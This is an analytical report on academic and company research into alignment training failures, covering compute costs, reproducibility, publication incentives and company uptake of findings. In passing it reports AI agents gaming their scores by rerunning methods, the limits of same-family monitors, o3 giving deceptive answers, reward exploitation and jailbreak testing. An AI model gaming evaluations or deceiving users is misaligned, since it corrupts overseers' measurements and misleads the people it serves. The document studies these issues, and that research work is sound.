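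*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that one round of safety training took ten hours on eight GPUs. If fine-tuning a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters takes that long, one run uses 80 GPU-hours and costs about $150 at the rental price. Five runs with different random seeds cost about $740. Comparing three training methods on four datasets, with five seeds for each combination, takes 60 runs and costs about $8,900. Many experiments cost much less. In the same paper, fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples took only about three minutes.

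Some tests also need repeating because their results are erratic. One automated attack that Qi's group used sometimes failed, so they ran it ten times against each model and averaged the three most successful attempts. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it takes ten times as much computing.

Pretraining takes much more computing power. Khandelwal's group timed a few training steps for Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, and calculated how long full training would take. A model with 1 billion parameters would need 18 days on four A100s, and one with 6.9 billion, which is still small by current standards, would need 77 days on eight. A research grant could cover the larger run, but few groups could occupy a shared machine for 11 weeks, and a mistake in the training data could mean starting again.

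Research agents are a newer expense. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

| Work | Computing | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 7B or 8B model once | 8 GPUs for 10 hours | $150 |
| Repeat with five seeds | 8 GPUs for 50 hours | $740 |
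| Compare three methods on four datasets, with five seeds | 8 GPUs for 25 days | $8,900 |
| Pretrain a 1B model | 4 GPUs for 18 days | $3,200 |
| Pretrain a 6.9B model | 8 GPUs for 77 days | $27,000 |
| Run five research agents for 48 hours | Company interface | $960, plus GPUs |

For most fine-tuning studies, people probably cost more than computing. In the survey by Hao's group, the median project had four contributors and lasted about four months.

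### The gap between universities and companies

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities produced one on their own and five with companies. The research group Epoch AI chooses the notable models by hand, so the list doesn't include every model, but the imbalance is too large for the selection to explain.

These figures cover only who builds models. Hao's group counted research papers on large general-purpose models at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and found that 4,851 had a senior author from academia and 1,425 had one from industry. Government money supported about 85% of the papers that listed a type of funder, although most papers gave no funding details.

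More hardware brings only slightly more citations. In the Nanjing group's data for 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the reported computing capability but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjustment for topic, year and conference, a paper with ten times the hardware ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. A group with four GPUs can therefore publish influential work, but citations do not show whether its findings hold for the largest models.

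### What public schemes supply

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American scheme for giving researchers and teachers access to computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. An older NSF programme for sharing computers, ACCESS, has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current award ends in 2027. The most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on these national resources between 2014 and 2023, so shared machines do not automatically reach the groups with the least hardware of their own.

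In August 2026, NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs. The hubs are meant to support AI use across the sciences, so alignment researchers will have to share them with many other fields.

Britain gives academics time on national supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Through the Alignment Project, it also promised up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). Divided equally among 60 projects, the full amount would be about £83,000 each, enough for several hundred of the ten-hour training runs in the estimate above. The government expected a second round when it awarded the first grants in February 2026, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard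 AI development*, but the UK AI Security Institute no longer expects one this year.

The Alignment Project's credits are the clearest example of computing set aside for alignment research. The published totals for NAIRR and ACCESS do not separate alignment from other subjects, so they do not show how much public computing has gone to research on alignment training failures. The best-known results appear, from their acknowledgements, to have used little public computing.

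### Whether findings from small models carry over

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities cannot compete with companies at the technological frontier and should focus on evaluating and curating knowledge. A more pessimistic argument is that the important alignment failures appear only in frontier models, which universities cannot work on, so what universities learn from small models does not transfer. If this is right, universities have little to contribute on alignment.

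The first premise is not true in general. Researchers explained likelihood displacement using models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and shallow safety alignment using models with 7 billion. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model. Sycophancy appears in open models with 3 billion parameters and in the newest commercial models.

Other failures do depend on scale. Training on insecure code consistently caused emergent misalignment only in the largest open-weight models. In simulations by Pan and colleagues, some agents exploited a faulty reward only above a certain size. Researchers experimenting on a 7-billion-parameter chatbot would probably not have predicted how OpenAI's agents came to breach Hugging Face. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new in frontier models or seemed too minor in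 weaker ones. Others may appear only when agents work for days, and researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. A weaker premise is therefore plausible, namely that researchers who study only small models will miss some failures, possibly including the most dangerous ones.

Universities cannot pretrain a frontier model, but they can experiment on some very large ones. Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Outsiders usually lack access to the training process, which more GPUs would not give them. According to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Qi's group was limited in what it could test because it did not have Meta's alignment data.

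Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if failures found in small models worked differently in large ones. The evidence on this varies by failure. The DPO loss leaves out the same things at every model size, so likelihood displacement remains possible in large models. It may cause serious harm more or less often in them, because that depends on the model, the data and the training settings. The effect of model size also varied between experiments on over-optimisation. Experiments on a small model can therefore reveal a mechanism without reliably predicting how large its effect will be elsewhere.

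### Anthropic's automated researchers

The Anthropic study directly tested whether remedies developed on small models also worked on larger ones. It covered ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of published research, proposed training methods and saw one another's results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a newer Nvidia GPU, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

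Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score that a method closed. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which favours methods that improve scores on every benchmark. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 40%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give, and a method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall.

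For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. The methods reduced bad behaviour in most conversations with an automated auditor that invented new scenarios. This is good evidence that researchers can use half an hour of training on a small model to find a remedy worth trying on a larger one.

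The study is weaker evidence about frontier models. A model 4.7 times the size of the largest starting model would still have only about 33 billion parameters. The researchers also chose combinations of model and failure in which the small model already showed the problem and had room to improve, so the study could not show whether important failures are absent from small models. They tested remedies rather than explanations, and did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

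The remedies may also have weakened the models' other abilities. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their tests were too small to detect moderate losses reliably. The selected methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A company would probably want a more precise test before using one of these methods in a product.

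In a further experiment, with a model much closer to the frontier, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% in an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The experiment may have needed only modest computing power, but no university could have run it without Anthropic's unreleased checkpoint.

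### What this means for universities

A university could afford most of the study. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 at the reported rate and, with one GPU each, use at most 240 GPU-hours. But it would depend on a company to supply the agents. *After the Award* (2026) lists several company programmes for academics, including Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program and OpenAI's ChatGPT for academic researchers. A company can change the terms of such a programme or withdraw it, which is harder to do with model weights that a university has already downloaded.

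Human researchers may struggle to compete with agents at improving known benchmarks. The study collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. However, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that the agents needed little guidance on this kind of task.

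The agents did need earlier research. Without the literature review, they closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 29.4% with it, although this comparison rests on single runs. Academic explanations also influenced the human proposals. The best one for reducing deception avoided preference training and cited the loss of refusals that Razin's group had found. Benchmarks mattered too, because methods developed on only one did not generalise well. Universities can still do valuable work by identifying failures that nobody measures yet, explaining their causes and building varied tests for them, much of which needs only a few GPUs.

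Universities can also check results independently with little hardware. In the Anthropic study, Claude models proposed most of the methods, reviewed the code, looked for cheating and judged the audits. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result, but a monitor from the same family of models may miss the same problems the agents miss. A university group could rerun the winning methods with new seeds, different judges and larger tests of general ability for much less than the original search cost.

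## Reproducibility and publication incentives

Reproducing a finding about alignment training can mean repeating a run with the same code and model, or finding the effect in other models or in a system that a company has deployed. Repeating a run can expose errors and results that were due to chance. Tests on other models show how general the effect is, and tests on a deployed system show whether it reaches users.

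Even an exact repeat takes more than the model and the training code. Chandna and colleagues examined the code behind the research on misleading answers and found that it had cut most of each passage before the model received it. Results also depend on the program that marks the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers and their errors. In one audit it describes, the auditors rewrote correct answers in an equivalent form, and four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers. Two groups could therefore run the same model and report quite different accuracy.

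### What open releases make possible

| What outsiders have | What they can do |
|---|---|
| A paid interface | Test the deployed product while the company keeps that version running |
| Weights | Repeat experiments on the finished model and compare it with others |
| Weights and training data | Also check whether the model saw the test questions in training |
| Weights, data, code and intermediate checkpoints | Also repeat the developer's training and find the stage at which an effect appears |

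Few models qualify for the last row of the table. The Allen Institute for AI comes close with OLMo, a family of models with published training data and checkpoints, and Tülu, its openly documented recipe for the later stages of training. Yang's group could trace sycophancy from stage to stage only because developers had released versions of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 from each stage. The largest of those models had 8 billion parameters, so none was comparable to a leading commercial product.

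Access to a model's weights may not be enough to resolve conflicting findings. Casper and colleagues describe recent studies in which removing dangerous biology from the pretraining data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of it. Another study found that filtering did not work for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It is hard to say why the results differ, because developers often do not report how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering.

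When a company retires a model, as OpenAI did with its flattering update of GPT-4o, outsiders can no longer repeat experiments on it or test new explanations. Retirement also affects research on open-weight models, because many groups use a commercial model as the judge, and a replacement may rate identical answers differently. Open weights remain available to researchers after release, but the developer cannot recall them if they prove dangerous. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because it controlled every copy, but it could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

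### How little developers document

A researcher who finds the same failure in an open-weight model and a commercial one would want to know whether similar training data caused it, but companies seldom publish enough to answer that. For *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Chalkidis, of the University of Copenhagen, searched the public documents of six model series (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions. The questions covered what the developer wanted the model to do, who decided that, how the developer chose and trained its raters, where the prompts came from, how much preference data it collected, and whether it filtered or published the data.

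OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT answered most of them. It gave the raters' ages, education and locations (53% were in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States), described how OpenAI had screened them, and linked to their instructions. For GPT-4 and later models, Chalkidis found no further information on how OpenAI selected raters, chose prompts or filtered data. Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons from its early research, but its documents on later Claude models do not include the amount of feedback it collected. Google's documents on Gemini do not give the volume of preference data or describe any filtering.

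Across the six model series, developers mostly explained what kind of feedback they collected and how they used it in training. They said much less about who the raters were, and rarely said whether helpfulness or safety took priority when the two conflicted. Chalkidis notes that as a series matures, its documents give more space to benchmark results and new capabilities and less to alignment.

The survey covers only what companies wrote down, so a company with a blank entry may still have had a procedure. It also leaves out OLMo and DeepSeek, so it does not describe the most open developers. Still, the missing information is what researchers most need, since raters' instructions, their backgrounds and the prompts they see could all affect whether they reward flattery.

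### Random rewards that improved one model family

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading results from a single model family can be. The study is about mathematical training rather than alignment training failures, but it used GRPO and small open-weight models, as much of the research on those failures does. The group, based mainly at the University of Washington, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Normally a checker gives each answer one point if it is right and none if it is wrong. The group tried other rewards. One gave points by coin toss, another rewarded only answers that matched a wrong answer the model often gave, and a third rewarded any answer that contained a box, the requested format for the final result.

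| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Common wrong answers | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Boxed answers | 13.8 | 10.3 |

The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, before training and 70.8% after training with rewards assigned by coin toss. These tests use only 30 questions a year from AIME, an American mathematics competition, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

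With wrong or random rewards, models from the Llama and OLMo 2 families mostly stayed level or got worse. Both OLMo 2 models improved significantly only when right answers earned the reward. The group also retested two training methods that other researchers recently proposed, one of which used a single worked example. Both methods worked well on Qwen models but often produced no gain on others.

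Part of the explanation was that the Qwen model already had a habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under every false reward, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, about half the gain from training on right answers. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

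Random rewards penalise good answers as often as they reinforce them, so it is less obvious why they would strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability. With a 20% limit, a token at 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Common habits therefore have more room to grow than rare ones. When the group switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although individual runs varied widely.

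NSF, DARPA, two Singaporean state bodies and private funders supported the work.

### Memorised test questions

A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a group mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, repeated the experiment with the same set-up in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and got the same pattern. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 and either did little for Llama or lowered its score. This replicated the finding but did not settle what it meant.

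Researchers had measured the Qwen base model's starting score with questions wrapped in a chat format it had never learned. The model scored much better on plain questions, so much of the apparent improvement from training only brought it up to a score it could already reach.

Wu and colleagues also suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included MATH-500, so they gave each model the first 60% of every problem and had it generate the rest.

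| Model and test | Completed the problem word for word | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The model had very probably seen the problems before, because it could finish more than half of them word for word. On LiveMathBench, whose problems appeared after Qwen2.5, it could not finish any of them this way.

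Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only rewards for right answers steadily improved performance on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. They concluded that contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, was the main reason false rewards had seemed to work.

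The original study contained a hint of this. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, rewards for right answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Wu's group found a matching drop in memorisation. Qwen completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems word for word and none of the 2025 problems.

Alibaba had released Qwen's weights but not its training data, so the Fudan group had to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. With OLMo, a researcher could search the training data for the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) supported the Fudan group's inference by tracing the retrieval of memorised solutions to a few middle layers of Qwen 2.5.

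### Gains that memorisation does not explain

Contamination only partly explains the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found similar gains in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They also argued that clipping gives no useful signal about which answers to prefer. In their account, random rewards do less harm to a model that is already fairly accurate because it produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded.

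Because OLMo is open, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) were able to run a sharper test in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took two checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun to train it on more carefully chosen data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and did this 16 times for each of two sets of answers.

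| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more each time, although both had received identical answers and rewards. The gap between them therefore cannot be due to differences in how many wrong answers earned points by chance. Memorised answers cannot fully explain the gains either, because the test problems were newly generated. Mao and colleagues think random training can draw out abilities a model has acquired but does not yet use reliably. That is plausible, but it restates the result as much as it explains it, because they identify such abilities by how well the training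 works.

The table also shows that a single run can mislead. In the second row, the best of 16 runs reached 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A group that could afford only one run might have reported a large gain or none. This variation may be one reason Shao and colleagues saw no benefit from random rewards in the finished OLMo 2 model, though they also used different test problems.

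The original gains are still not evidence of better reasoning. The revised version of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, states that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", and urges researchers to test their methods on several model families. This advice was overdue, since most papers on whether this kind of training really works had used Qwen 2.5 models, according to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by a co-author of the study.

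Results on faulty rewards also depend on the model tested. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% when none did. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards. Researchers who each tested only one of these models would reach opposite conclusions about whether training tolerates a great deal of error. Several follow-up experiments on emergent misalignment, including those by Nadaf, Rao's group and Zhang's group, each used a single Qwen2.5 model. Their results may well hold for other models, but testing a second model family would be a better use of computing time than sampling more answers from the first.

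### Company money and citations

Researchers might run more of these checks if their careers depended on them. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025), a study from the French national research centre CNRS, describes how universities and grant agencies still judge academics largely by publications and citations, and give them much less credit for code. Earlier studies in various fields found that most of the code academics share is poorly maintained and often does not run, which makes even repeating a study exactly difficult.

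Company-funded AI papers tend to be cited more. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using the funders named in their acknowledgements. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about 51% of the total. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with only public or non-profit funding and 2% of those that named no funder.

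The study, from the University of Göttingen, does not show that company money causes the extra citations, because companies may choose groups that are already successful or subjects that are already popular. Acknowledgements leave out salaries, so a paper written entirely by company staff might count as unfunded. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, was missing from the database. Above all, the data end in 2022, before most of the research on alignment training failures existed, so the figures describe only the system of rewards in which that research developed.

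It is also uncertain whether working with companies changes what academics study. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) identified 1,919 joint papers among 20,549 from two conferences between 2010 and 2023. Academics led most of the joint papers, and the content did not differ significantly from that of other papers. Houssard, however, found that mixed teams' questions and ways of working were closer to those of companies, and that their papers and code were more successful. The two studies used different samples and measures, and neither examined safety research separately.

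### Which safety topics get attention

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington).

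Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and by the end of the period only academics were paying much attention to ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with risks that arise in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial advice. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for the companies' neglect, since a company has little reason to publicise harm done by its own product. That cannot explain why universities did hardly any better. Their other explanation, that outsiders rarely get the conversation logs and incident reports they would need, fits both figures.

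The method has several weaknesses. OpenAI's o3-mini sorted the papers into topics from their titles and abstracts, and a keyword search picked out the high-risk uses, so it would miss relevant papers that used different wording. The group left out system cards, where companies report much of their testing, and did not search Meta's website for papers missing from the main database. Princeton and the University of Texas at Austin are not among the six universities sampled, so the study probably omits the best-known research on likelihood displacement, shallow safety alignment and length bias, unless a co-author worked at one of the chosen institutions. The study is reasonable evidence about the 11 prominent institutions it covers, but weaker evidence about academic research as a whole.

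Citations were even more concentrated than papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for its safety research than any of the six universities. An academic who wants citations therefore has good reason to work on topics those companies have made prominent.

Companies also decide which of their own results to release. Strauss and colleagues report that companies increasingly keep findings internal and have tied research teams more closely to product teams. Academics who accept privileged access from a company often need its approval before they publish. These limits can protect users' privacy or keep an unfixed weakness secret, but they also mean the published record may under-represent failures that companies found first, by an amount outsiders cannot estimate.

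### Novelty, replication and the arXiv cap

If hiring committees count papers and citations, a researcher gains more from a new result than from confirming someone else's. Recent work on random rewards partly supports this. Wu and colleagues repeated the original experiment, but as the first step in a paper that also offered a new explanation and a new test set. Mao and colleagues likewise introduced a new way to probe a model's abilities. Replications do get published in this field, but usually alongside new claims. A plain confirmation, or an unexplained failure to find an effect, is harder to publish. None of the studies above measures how often such results go unpublished, so the size of the problem is unknown.

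Researchers can also be rewarded for casting doubt on others' work if their findings are striking enough. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, accepted *Spurious Rewards*, which suggests that other researchers' results might not hold up.

The growing number of papers makes checking harder. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the server where most AI papers first appear, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

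The cap did not reduce total submissions at first. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) that the server received 42,152 submissions in October, a record at the time and about 4% more than in September. One month is too short to judge the policy. The total might have risen further without it, and a large group can spread its papers among several submitters.

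The cap could help or hurt replication. Researchers limited to two papers a month may combine small results into more thorough papers, with the extra models and repeated runs that the random-reward experiments lacked. But they may also drop short replications first, because these bring the least credit and can look insubstantial to a moderator. Few academics working on alignment submit more than two papers a month, so for most of them the cap will matter less than the time reviewers and readers have for each paper.

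### Whether academics are rewarded for failures and not for fixes

One complaint about this research is that academics earn credit for breaking models and leave companies to fix them. A single vivid example can show that a failure exists, but a fix has to work across many models and attacks without making the models less useful. Examples are also cheaper and quicker to produce, and more likely to make the news. If citations and publicity decide careers, researchers will tend to produce too many demonstrations and too few fixes.

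The best-known papers do not fit that description well. Seven of the eight in the earlier comparison of funders are about failures, and four of those also tested remedies: the papers on likelihood displacement, shallow safety alignment, fine-tuning that removes safeguards, and answer length. A fifth, on faulty rewards in simulations, tested automatic detectors, and the other two measured effects on people. The researchers also openly reported when a remedy worked only in part.

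A defender of the complaint could answer that a paper can propose a remedy without fixing the problem. Researchers usually test their own remedies, on small models, against the failures they designed them to fix. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies for checker errors against only one kind of error. Lamparth and colleagues' review of bias corrections and Li's comparison of DPO variants were similarly discouraging.

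Researchers get about as much credit for proposing a remedy as for exposing a failure, because both are new. They are not rewarded for testing other people's remedies side by side, on several model families and with repeated runs, or for maintaining the code so that developers can use it. Companies have the computing power for such comparisons and a direct interest in the results, but no obligation to publish them.

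## How findings reached company practice

Companies seldom publish their comparisons of alignment methods, so outsiders have to infer academic influence from technical papers, developer guides and system cards. A few of these documents credit a university finding directly. More often they show only that a company changed something after a paper appeared, not that the paper was the reason.

### Four grades of uptake

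Uptake is a traceable change in a company's testing, training or product that follows from an outside finding. Evidence of uptake falls into four grades.

| Grade | What the company does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Refers to the finding | A reference in a company document |
| Testing | Tests its models for the failure | A named outside benchmark, or a test whose outside source the company cites |
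| Training | Changes its training because of the finding | A description of the change, and a statement that the finding was a reason for it |
| Product | Changes a product or service because of the finding | The same, for the product |

A citation shows that someone at the company knew of the finding, even though it changes nothing by itself. A company can skip lower grades, for instance by withdrawing a risky feature it never tested.

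The timing of a change in company practice is, by itself, poor evidence that a paper caused it. Large companies release new models every few months, so some relevant change will follow almost any paper. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company acted on a paper, and that acting on it would certainly have led to a change. If the company ignored the paper, it still had a 60% chance of making a similar change within the year for its own reasons. Seeing the change should then raise the outsider's estimate only from 50% to 63%.

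### University benchmarks in system cards

Adoption in testing is the easiest kind to document, because companies name many of the benchmarks they use. StrongREJECT, a benchmark from a group mainly at Berkeley, tests resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The group found that many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced vague or useless answers, so its automatic grader scored whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was.

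OpenAI used only part of the Berkeley group's work. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company inserted known jailbreaks into its own test requests and had its own graders check whether the answers broke company policy. It did not use the group's main contribution, a measure of how useful an answer would be to an attacker.

The test soon became too easy. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe answers at least 99.5% of the time in all four categories, and the older GPT-4o did so 94% to 98% of the time. For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, OpenAI removed the examples that all its models consistently handled safely, because the test was otherwise "highly saturated". By the time of its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI had replaced the test with a harder one in which an attacker adapts over several turns.

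The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use attacks generated by other models and adaptive attackers. When an attacker gets n attempts, the model succeeds only if it withstands all n. A model that withstood each attempt 99% of the time, independently of the others, would withstand 100 attempts only 37% of the time. The adaptive test also scores answers by whether they could meaningfully help with a harmful request. This resembles the idea behind the Berkeley grader, but OpenAI credits no outside source for it. StrongREJECT therefore reached the testing grade at OpenAI but had been dropped by March 2026.

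BBQ, a benchmark from New York University, has lasted longer. It asks questions about a short text that may not contain the answer, to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. It still has its own section in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, and in another Anthropic card from that year. OpenAI ran BBQ on its o1 model in 2024, but the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 cards report OpenAI's own test instead. That test gives a model more than 600 difficult prompts from users with names such as Brian or Ashley and looks for harmful differences between the answers. It is the only bias evaluation listed in the contents of the GPT-5.6 card.

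Companies also test their models with BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, but it is only loosely related to alignment training failures. A model can learn stereotypes in pretraining, and a poor score doesn't show that alignment training failed to remove them or made them worse.

Companies sometimes repurpose university benchmarks. CharXiv, developed mainly at Princeton, tests whether models can interpret charts from scientific papers. OpenAI removed the charts and checked whether its models would admit that they could not see them. Its o3 model gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. Academics supplied the questions, but OpenAI identified the failure, so the company adopted an academic tool rather than an academic finding.

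### DPO and the added term in Llama 3

Meta's Llama 3 is the clearest case of a company using this research in training. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024), credits Rafailov and colleagues for direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Meta used to train the models on preferences. Meta also tried reinforcement learning, but found that DPO needed less computing for large models and gave better results, particularly at following instructions. Just over a year after a mainly Stanford team published DPO, it had been used to train one of the most widely used families of open-weight models.

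The better evidence that Meta learned about a failure is a change it made to DPO, not its adoption of the training method. Meta added an SFT term on the preferred answers, with a weight of 0.2, partly to prevent what Razin and colleagues later called likelihood displacement.

Meta cites two papers for this. *Smaug* (2024), by Pal and colleagues, came from the company Abacus.AI, and *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), by Pang, Yuan and colleagues, came from Meta and New York University. In one experiment in the second paper, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 61.8% of a set of school mathematics problems after one round of ordinary DPO, and 73.1% when the loss included the extra term.

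Razin and colleagues published their work in October 2024, three months after Meta's report, so it cannot have prompted the training change. The change came from earlier research, some of it done inside Meta.

### Safety checks on fine-tuned models

OpenAI's fine-tuning service is harder to judge. When the company opened it for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it would screen customers' training data for unsafe material. That October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless datasets could also weaken a model's refusals. A filter for unsafe training data cannot catch this because the examples are harmless. The researchers told OpenAI about their findings before publishing, and warned readers that the company might add safeguards that were absent during the experiments.

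When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-4o in August 2024, it announced that it continuously ran automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models. Its developer guide later described testing each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocking any model that failed too many examples in a category. These checks address the weakness that academic researchers found, because testing the finished model can detect safety damage even when the fine-tuning data was harmless.

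OpenAI knew of the finding and later made a change that fits it, but did not give the research as the reason. A company that lets thousands of customers retrain its models would have good reason to test the results anyway, so this does not count as uptake. Had OpenAI cited the research, this would be a change at the product grade. The checks also had limits, since Schreiber and Goldstein could still produce emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

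### Corrections for length

Academics corrected public rankings of chatbots for length before companies reported doing the same in their own tests. AlpacaEval, a Stanford benchmark, has an AI judge compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues fitted a formula to the judge's choices, which in simplified form is:

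P(model wins) = σ(q + c · ℓ)

Here q reflects the difference in quality, ℓ the difference in length, and c how strongly the judge favours length. The correction sets ℓ to zero. If q is 0.2 and c · ℓ is 0.6, the model wins 69% of comparisons before the correction and 55% after it. When the group told a GPT-4 model to be terse or wordy, its uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

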